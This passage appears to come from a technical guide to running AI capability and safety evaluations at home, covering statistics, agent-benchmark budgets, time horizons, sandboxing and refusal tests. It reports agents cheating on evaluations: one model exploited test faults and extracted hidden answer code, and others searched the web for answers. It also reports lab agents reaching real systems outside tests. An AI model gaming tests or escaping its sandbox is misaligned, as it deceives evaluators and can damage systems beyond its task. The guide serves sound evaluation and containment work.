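| 13 | 0 | 1.7 points | 3.1 to 9.9 |
| 30 | 17 | 3.4 points | −0.2 to 13.2 |
| 40 | 27 | 4.1 points | −1.5 to 14.5 |

The two versions clearly differ in the first case, but the result is uncertain in the other two. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published totals, but they could with a file containing 200 lines of right and wrong answers.

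Larger tests support stronger claims. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2 — W4A16 (INT4) + BF16 MTP* reports that another 4-bit version solved 410 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the 8-bit version solved 411. The unpaired interval for the difference is about 5 points either side of zero. This is good evidence against a large loss, although a loss of 2 or 3 points would still fit these results.

Testing on several benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 23%. In the earlier five-test comparison of GLM-5.2 at 16 and 4 bits, which Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* also gives, the GSM8K loss is 2.3 standard errors in an unpaired analysis. That would be significant for a single test, but the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for sets of intervals, requires about 2.6 standard errors for five comparisons. A paired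 analysis might well put the loss above that threshold.

### How many questions a small difference needs

Before starting a long run, a researcher can calculate whether the test is large enough to answer the question. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none:

questions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

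For two unpaired scores near 85%, the variance is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Detecting a difference of 2 points (0.02) then takes 7.85 × 0.255 ÷ 0.0004, or about 5,000 questions per model. With a paired comparison the variance is roughly the share of questions on which exactly one model is right:

| Difference to detect | Unpaired | Paired, 20% of questions flip | Paired, 10% of questions flip |
|---|---|---|---|
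| 5 points | 800 | 620 | 310 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 15,700 | 7,800 |

To pair the results, the researcher only needs to ask both models the same questions and keep the individual results. Pairing helps most when the two models agree on most questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces how often random sampling flips a result between right and wrong.

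At the 64 tokens a second measured on a DGX Spark, 2,000 questions with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each would take three and a half days per model. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example with a 3-point difference, but GPQA Diamond has only a fifth as many. If 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect from one model to the other, GPQA Diamond can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Faster hardware improves this only if the owner uses it to repeat the questions.

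### The dispute over normal approximations

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Miller recommends this approach for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulated tests of 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

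The failure is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a model answers 180 of 180 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, gives 97.9% to 100%, as *LatentMD* (2026) points out for this case. It is also easy to compute:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

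For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 18 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%, while Wilson's runs from 70% to 97%. With 170 correct out of 200, the two barely differ: the normal interval runs from 80.1% to 89.9% and Wilson's from 79.4% to 89.3%.

Arawjo's results suggest that the problem is real but narrower than Bowyer and colleagues' title implies. On samples from real benchmark results, normal intervals covered the true score 84.9% of the time with 15 questions but 94.9% with 100. In Arawjo's simulations, which included very easy and very hard tests, coverage with 100 questions was only 91.3%. On the real data, the Wilson interval covered the true score about 96% of the time at every sample size. However, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage could be as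 low as 89%, in a case with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

Recommendations for paired results conflict. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the models' accuracy. Their main experiments simulate data under the same kind of assumption, which favors the method, although they also tested some mismatches. Arawjo compared it with the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two flip counts and two to the number of questions before applying the normal formula. Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage (91.7% against 89.0%) and fewer false alarms. For small tests, Arawjo and Bowyer's team both advise against the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions.

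A home researcher can use the Wilson interval for one score and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference, even though the dispute over formulas continues. On a test of 100 questions, the choice of formula usually changes coverage by a few percentage points, but ignoring shared sources reduced coverage to 51% in Qiu's experiment.

### Benchmark compression

If earlier models have already answered every question on a benchmark, their results show which questions are most informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, turns this into a model. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

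P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker (a person or model), *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0, a model with ability 1 has an 82% chance of answering correctly and a model with ability −1 has an 18% chance.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) shrinks large benchmarks using a version of this theory that gives each model several abilities instead of one. It fits the question parameters to earlier models' results and selects 100 questions that represent the rest. A new model answers only those 100, and its answers and the fitted parameters are used to predict its score on the full test. For MMLU, the average error was under 2%.

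Selecting the questions helps, but less than it first appears. A random sample of 100 questions has an average error of about 2.8 points for a model that scores 85% and 3.7 points for one that scores 70%. If the published average error of 2% is in percentage points, the 100 selected questions are about as accurate as roughly 200 to 330 random ones, and the error will be larger for some models. A researcher cannot use two estimates, each typically off by 2 points, to find out whether 4-bit compression lowers a model's score by 2 points.

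Flash-HELM saves more computation by taking on an easier task, ranking models. HELM is a Stanford collection of 42 test scenarios that cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Perlitz and colleagues preserved nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. Flash-HELM applies this finding by first testing every model with little computation, then using more only on those near the top. Another method, Anchor Points, ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt using 1 to 30 examples.

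A small sample of questions is enough to rank models when most of their scores are far apart. It is not enough to compare two versions of one model that may differ by a single point, which is the comparison home researchers most often need.

### Old question parameters and new models

Compression by item response theory works only if a question's difficulty stays the same from one generation of models to the next. The tinyBenchmarks result cannot confirm this for current models, since it dates from February 2024, before reasoning models became common. There are good reasons to expect some drift:

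- Long reasoning makes multi-step calculations much easier but does little for obscure facts, so the order of difficulty can change.
- Questions that have leaked into training data become easy for newer models regardless of their ability.
- Strong models get most of the selected questions right. A question with a 95% chance of a correct answer carries about a fifth as much information about ability as an otherwise similar one with a 50% chance.

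Compressed models may fit the old parameters even less well. Removing experts from GLM-5.2 hurt its knowledge far more than its ability to write short programs, and models may not ordinarily differ from each other in this way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that difficulty carries over. Hugging Face's article reports that choosing agent tasks of medium difficulty, based on earlier pass rates, preserved rankings as systems changed. But that method cut the number of tasks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 and did not have to predict exact scores.

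A home researcher could test the assumption without running a model. Public collections now include question-by-question results from recent models. One that Arawjo used, OpenEval, covers models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. For each recent model with results on a whole benchmark, the researcher would predict the full score from the 100 selected questions and compare it with the actual score. If the predictions are off by about 2 points on average, some too high and some too low, the old parameters still work. If most predictions are too low, the newer models do better on the remaining questions than the old parameters imply.

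Checking a single new model on a home machine is less conclusive. If the model scores 85%, a random sample of 300 further questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so it would reliably detect only prediction errors of about 6 points or more. A precise check would require running as many questions as the method was meant to save.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In 2025, Bowyer and colleagues wrote that many models had largely saturated tests like MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K scores in the published GLM-5.2 comparisons range from about 93% to 97%. With so few points left, and possibly some errors in the answer key, a higher score is weak evidence that one strong model is better than another.

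Saturated tests can still detect faults. If a model that should score 95% on GSM8K scores 85%, something is wrong, and a few hundred questions are enough to notice the drop. An easy test with short answers is often the most efficient first run for a home researcher checking a new model file or inference engine.

Contamination is harder to deal with because it raises scores without any visible sign. It matters less when comparing two versions of one model, since both were trained on the same data. The effect may still not cancel completely, because compression could affect memorised and reasoned answers differently.

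A researcher can look for contamination by rewriting public questions with new names and numbers, as GSM-Symbolic does, and asking the model both versions. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 original questions correctly but only 80 of the rewritten ones, with 18 answered correctly only in the original version and 3 only in the rewritten version. The 95% interval for the 15-point drop is about 6.5 to 23.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

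The score might also drop because the new numbers make the questions harder. An open-weight model released before the benchmark provides a control, because it cannot have memorised the questions. If its score drops by a similar amount, the rewriting probably made the test harder. This is one of the few experiments for which old downloaded models are more useful than the latest API.

### What 100 new questions can establish

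One person can realistically write a private set of 100 new questions. If a model answers 85 of them correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 77% to 91%.

A hundred new questions are enough to expose a large gap between public and private performance. If a model scores 85% on a public test with thousands of questions, a researcher with 100 new ones of equal difficulty could reliably detect a drop of about 10 points. The researcher could also separate two models whose true scores differ by about 9 points, provided the models disagree on only 10% of the questions. If a model fails all 100, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its success rate is 3.7%, which is strong evidence that it cannot usually solve that kind of problem under those conditions.

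A private set of this size is too small to detect a 1- or 2-point drop from compression, or to rank three similar models. It is also a poor basis for estimating a lag in months. The researcher would need to run several closed models with known release dates on the same questions, which would expose the private questions to the models' providers. Models released a few months apart may also differ by less than the error bars.

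How the author chooses the questions can matter as much as their number. Many people try draft questions on whatever model they have and keep those it gets wrong, which makes the scores of that model and others with similar weaknesses too low. If the new questions are harder than the public ones, a model's lower score on them looks like contamination of the public test. Running an older model on both sets helps distinguish difficulty from contamination, as long as that model predates the public test.

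The result also applies only to questions like the ones the author wrote. A hundred chemistry problems adapted from ten textbook exercises provide limited evidence about chemistry and almost none about reasoning in general. Drawing the problems from a hundred different sources would provide broader evidence without increasing the time needed to run the test, though the problems would take longer to write.

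## Agent tasks: token budgets, costs and time horizons

An agent test gives a model a job that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. One difficult job can use more tokens than a whole run of GPQA Diamond, which makes agent tests the hardest capability measurements to make at home.

### How an agent test runs

Most agent tests follow a loop that researchers call ReAct, for "reasoning and acting":

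1. The harness starts a sandbox, a closed-off environment that holds the task's files and tools.
2. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of the tools.
3. The model reasons about the task and writes a command, for example to open a file.
4. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the transcript.
5. The scaffold sends the whole transcript back to the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, steps or time.
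6. A program checks the result. For a software repair, it runs the project's tests. For a hacking task, it looks for a secret string that the model should only be able to find by breaking in.

Resending the transcript at every step uses most of an agent's tokens. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by a tool. After 100 steps the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has received 9.9 million tokens of input because each step resends all the earlier ones. Doubling the number of steps would use about four times as many tokens. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

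Long tasks eventually fill the context window. Many scaffolds then ask the model to summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

### What larger budgets reveal

How much an agent achieves depends partly on when the evaluator stops it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for the UK's AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks of up to 100 tasks each, using the same ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement.

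The team recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million, so one long run supplies the result for every smaller budget. The gains over the budgets that evaluators usually allow varied greatly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
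|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Token budgets still matter for software tasks, where the gains are small because evaluators already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that software scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

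Token budgets matter a great deal in hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model finished AISI's 32-step cyber range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. At 80% success, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated frontier horizon on the narrow tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

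Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent wastes none. AISI took the cheapest successful attempt at each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and compared it with the time the task takes a person. Tokens rose with human time to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. (The last figure looks too high for the fitted curve. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so if an hour's work takes a few million tokens, a week's should take a few hundred million at most.)

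### Fifty million tokens on a home machine

The DGX Spark that ran GLM-5.3-Flash generated 64 tokens a second. Dividing 50 million tokens by that speed gives an incorrect estimate of 9 days.

A speed of 64 tokens a second is too high for one agent, because it was the total for eight short answers. Eight agents running at once would also each have too little context for long files. One agent running alone gets 17.7 tokens a second, which raises the estimate to 33 days.

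The model also generates far fewer tokens than the budget, because AISI's budgets count input, output and reasoning together, and most of the input is earlier transcript resent at each step. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens at each step, the tool returns 1,000, and the scaffold compacts the transcript at 60,000. An average step then counts as 30,000 tokens, so a budget of 50 million covers about 1,670 steps, in which the model generates only 1.7 million tokens.

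An inference engine can avoid rereading the old transcript by keeping its key-value cache from one step to the next and processing only the new text. This works only while the beginning of the transcript stays exactly the same. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of every message, for example, forces the engine to read everything again. If the machine reads 500 tokens a second, an assumed figure, the estimates are:

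| Assumption | Time for a 50-million-token attempt |
|---|---|
| All tokens generated at 64 a second | 9 days |
| All tokens generated at 17.7 a second | 33 days |
| 1.7 million generated, all input read afresh | 53 hours |
| 1.7 million generated, old input cached | 27 hours |

A model that reasons at length takes longer. At 5,000 output tokens per step, decode alone would take about five days. Tools also add time, so an agent's running time is not proportional to the tokens it generates, as *Timely Machine* (2026) points out. For example, compiling a large program takes just as long however fast the model is. The sandbox also needs memory, and GLM-5.3-Flash left only 11 GiB free on the Spark, so a second computer is a better place to run the sandbox.

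One attempt of this size is feasible at home, but a full evaluation is not. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks with five attempts each, which would take 400 days if every attempt lasted 27 hours. Most attempts would finish earlier, because most tasks that a model can solve need far fewer tokens, but the hard tasks would still occupy the machine for months.

Published budgets are hard to compare because researchers count tokens differently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows 100 million tokens per task and counts cached input in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allows 5 million, but counts each cached token as a tenth of a token and each output token as two. By that method, the 50 million tokens in the example above would count as fewer than 10 million. A home researcher should report output, uncached input and cached input tokens separately so readers can convert them to either system.

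### Why a stopped run gives only a lower bound

If an agent is stopped at 2.5 million tokens without succeeding, it might have succeeded at 3 million or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the evaluator counts it as an ordinary failure, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget.

Not all failed attempts run out of tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a second model ended an attempt when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. When agents received feedback, 39% of unsuccessful attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-bench Pro, where nearly all the others were stopped for repetition. A larger budget would probably help on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench Pro the agents had mostly stopped producing new answers, at least with this scaffold.

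A home researcher can learn more from the same runs by recording why each one stopped and plotting the score against tokens used. If the curve is flat after the first quarter of the budget, the final score is probably close to the most this set-up can achieve. If the curve is still rising at the end, the budget was too small.

Time limits cause the same problem on slow hardware. Keeping only the token limit makes the result depend less on the machine, although the agent may still fail time-sensitive tasks.

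The researcher can also divide a budget among several short attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. The short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro, where they became worthwhile only near the maximum budget of 30 million tokens. Short attempts suit a home machine because several can run in a batch, but this success rate overstates practical ability when nobody can tell which of the ten answers is correct.

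### What agent tests cost over an API

The most detailed public accounts of cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that tests agents under common conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That is $1.84 per attempt, but the average hides an enormous spread. Hugging Face collected the cheapest and most expensive full runs on each benchmark:

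| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA (research with web search) | 165 | $7.80 to $2,829 |

Model prices explain much of this. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold matters too, because it determines how many steps the agent takes and how much text it resends. Spending more did not reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171.

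Almost anyone can afford the low end of these ranges. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a cost of $0.08 per software repair for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, and $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort. A researcher with $50 who wants one score for a large open-weight model would do much better to use a hosted copy than to spend weeks running the model from a drive.

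Newer tests have longer tasks and cost more. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced SemiAnalysis' benchmark of professional work in November. The benchmark allows eight hours per task, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* lists average costs per task of $51.41 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $16.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 10.9%.

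### Repeated runs and reliability

The $40,000 paid for only one run of each combination. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

Repeat runs matter because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only 1.7% of them (0.6⁸), so it could do some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

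Owning the hardware helps agent testing most when tasks must be run repeatedly. After the first run, each repeat takes only time and electricity, and nobody else can change the model between runs. But establishing high reliability takes many runs. If an agent succeeds on one task eight times out of eight, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends down to 68%. A researcher who cares about rare failures would do better to run 100 attempts at each of five short tasks than five attempts at each of 100 tasks.

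### Tests that require data-centre GPUs

Some agent tasks involve training other models, which requires a powerful GPU in addition to the hardware that runs the agent. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, gives the agent up to eight hours per task with one to six H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through the suite takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours, or $140 to $840 in rent. MLE-bench, from OpenAI, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions and allows 24 hours on an A10 GPU for each, or 1,800 GPU-hours in total. One run costs about $5,500, including fees for OpenAI's o1-preview model.

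Substituting a gaming card changes these tests, because an agent that has to make a training program run as fast as possible faces a different problem on different hardware. Its score is then no longer comparable with published ones. Renting the specified GPU for one RE-Bench task solves this and is cheap, since eight hours on a single H100 costs $20 at Hugging Face's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour.

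ResearchGym suits home hardware better. Each of its five research tasks allows 12 to 24 hours on one GPU with less than 24 GB of memory, plus $10 of API use. Three passes through all five tasks take up to 360 GPU-hours, about 15 days on one card. The agent would still have to run elsewhere, because a model like Qwen3.8-27B would fill the card that the experiments need.

### Cheaper subsets

Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty shrinks an agent benchmark only modestly, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 according to Hugging Face. That range comes from Ndzomga's study, but the study's own figures are a 44% to 70% cut in the number of tasks, or a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

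The rule keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since these carry the most information about ability. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, that leaves 21 of the 50 tasks.

Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks by using some agents' results to choose tasks, then ranking other agents on those tasks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and was 0.87 at worst. For random subsets of the same size, it sometimes fell to 0.54. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, and Ndzomga advises against the method for anyone who needs an absolute score.

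The savings are useful for a home researcher who wants to know which of three models makes the best agent. But somebody has to first run at least five to ten agents on the whole benchmark, and a big jump in ability makes the selection out of date. The rule also discards the tasks that hardly any agent can do, which are the ones that would show whether a new model has acquired a dangerous skill.

### How METR fits a time horizon

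Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. METR's solution is to rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve that relates success to human time:

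P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H ÷ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 2 hours and *s* is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an 8-hour one. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, about 24 minutes in this example.

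A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The agent's chance of success on a particular 2-hour task can be well above or below half. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The computing should take about a day, but METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The extra time goes to fixing equipment failures and faulty tasks, and to having people read suspicious transcripts for cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Kapoor and colleagues found agents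 that searched the internet for a benchmark's answers. A home researcher who counts passes without reading transcripts may count this kind of cheating as success.

### Why the suite runs out of long tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, which requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. The strongest models now solve most of the tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, so there are few failures to show where their success rate drops. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that the suite also has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those take a person. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

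New long tasks are expensive to make because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of professional work to add one point to the curve. METR has nevertheless extended the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

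Models fail sooner when token budgets are small, which makes the shortage of long tasks harder to notice. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR quotes AISI as saying that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on AISI's tasks would be too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is therefore probably less certain than its estimate of 2 hours at the smaller budget, although it describes the models' abilities better.

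*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that long time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real work that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports part of this: its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should do much better than that on METR tasks of the same length. But METR does not claim that its horizons apply to messy work with unclear goals, and it has found lower success on such tasks itself. The objection is therefore stronger against reading the chart as a forecast of automation than against the measurement itself.

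### The part of the curve within reach at home

A home researcher can estimate the curve for tasks that take a person between about a minute and two hours. At AISI's rate of millions of tokens for an hour's work, an attempt at an hour-long task might use 2 million tokens. With the step sizes assumed above, that is 67 steps and about an hour of decode on the DGX Spark. Six attempts at each of sixty tasks, averaging half an hour per attempt, would take seven and a half days.

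This range suits the models that run at home. The small Qwen model in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison scored below GPT-5, so its 50% horizon is probably under two hours on METR's kind of task. If the horizon is longer than the longest task in the set, the researcher has the same problem as METR on a smaller scale and should report only the 80% horizon, which lies among the shorter tasks.

Human completion times are harder to obtain than computing power. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so the fit takes an afternoon, but a researcher who writes new tasks needs several competent people to attempt each one. Guessing the times is much quicker, and on a logarithmic scale, a guess that is 50% too high for one task has a limited effect. But if all the guesses are 50% too high, the horizon will be too. Timing people on ten of the sixty tasks, chosen at random, would reveal such a bias.

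Home hardware has one advantage here, which is that a researcher can run open-weight models without a hosting company. To test open-weight models on its private tasks, METR has to find a company that runs them correctly and keeps no data.

### Keeping an agent off the home network

An agent that can run commands can damage whatever those commands reach. In several evaluations in 2026, laboratories' agents reached real systems that were not part of the test. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in July. These companies have security teams, whereas a home network typically has a router with an old password, a backup drive open to every computer in the house, and a browser logged in to the owner's bank.

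Models that run at home are weaker, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. Most of the danger comes from ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder or scanning neighbouring network addresses when asked to find a server.

Kapoor and colleagues' harness can run agents directly on the researcher's computer, in a container or in a virtual machine. Running them directly offers no protection. A container separates the agent's files and programs from the rest of the computer but shares the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let the agent out. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system and is much harder to escape. For hacking tasks, a virtual machine is the minimum sensible choice, preferably on a spare computer with nothing else on it.

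Neither containers nor virtual machines isolate the network by default. With the usual settings, a program inside either one can contact the internet and often the other devices in the house. A safer arrangement has these parts:

- The model runs outside the virtual machine, and the scaffold passes text between them. The agent needs no access to the computer that holds the weights.
- The virtual machine has no shared folders, passwords or API keys.
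- A firewall outside the virtual machine blocks all its connections, including those to the home network. If a task needs to download software, the traffic goes through a proxy that allows only listed sites and keeps a log. *Agent in a Bottle* routes its agents' internet access through a proxy for similar reasons.
- The researcher restores a clean copy of the virtual machine before each attempt, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next one.

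Before the first run, the researcher should log in to the virtual machine and confirm that it cannot reach the router's settings page, another computer in the house or an outside website. Blocking the internet also stops an agent from looking up the benchmark's answers, but it makes some tasks impossible. Scores from agents without internet access are not comparable with scores from agents that could search the web.

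## Safety tests that observe a model's behaviour

People use the phrase "safety test" for four different measurements. Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it, such as flattering the user or lying to finish a task. Safeguard strength is how reliably a model or service refuses harmful requests, including when people try to get around its refusals. Dangerous capability is how well a model can do harmful work. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources, such as a search engine.

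A result of one kind is weak evidence about the others. A model with excellent refusals may still be able to write working attack code, and a model that complies with everything may give advice that fails. The four kinds also differ in what they demand of a researcher:

| | Items | Repeats | Grader | Human subjects | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | hundreds of scenarios, with control versions | several per item, thousands for rare behaviour | second model, plus a hand-labelled sample | none | usually none |
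| Safeguard strength | harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | several per item | as above | none | a hosted service's terms, safe storage of replies |
| Dangerous capability | tasks with checkable results | several attempts with large token budgets | a program or an expert | none, unless the test times people | isolated machines, specialist advice for biology |
| Uplift | realistic tasks for people | one trial, dozens to hundreds of people | assessors who don't know who had the model | yes | ethics board, informed consent, often a laboratory |

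Propensity and safeguard tests suit home hardware best, since most of their items are short questions with short answers.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much the outcome depends on chance. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open-weight models (7 to 12 billion parameters) 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial help or full compliance.

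Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label over the 20 replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of five at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. (The five include the reply itself, so the real agreement is slightly lower.)

Repeating a request is most useful for finding out whether the model ever complies with it. For estimating the overall refusal rate, as for a benchmark score, adding new requests usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

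Larsen used a data-centre GPU, but one machine at home could repeat the work. Each model wrote 17,520 replies of up to 512 tokens, or at most about 9 million tokens. A DGX Spark reached 64 tokens a second with a far larger model. Even at that speed, generating one model's replies would take no more than 39 hours.

The choice of requests can matter more than the sampling. Llama's overall full-compliance rate was 5.9%, equivalent to about 52 of the 876 requests. It complied fully with the 112 copyright requests 45.9% of the time, equivalent to about 51 requests. Nearly all the full compliance in this test therefore seems to concern copyrighted text. It would be badly wrong to read the 5.9% as a rate of help with weapons or hacking, so a refusal rate needs a breakdown by subject.

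A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Over-refusal tests catch this with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a common set, has 250 of them. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran XSTest on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision, the models fully or partly refused between 17% and 26% of these safe requests.

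### Compressed models may refuse differently

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether checking a compressed model's answer quality, as is usual, is enough to establish that it is still safe. The study covers 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters and the llama.cpp, AWQ and GPTQ formats. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files tested. One more combination nearly met the same criteria.

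| Model and format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ (4-bit) | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ (4-bit) | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S (3-bit) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ (4-bit) | −0.3 | −12.3 |
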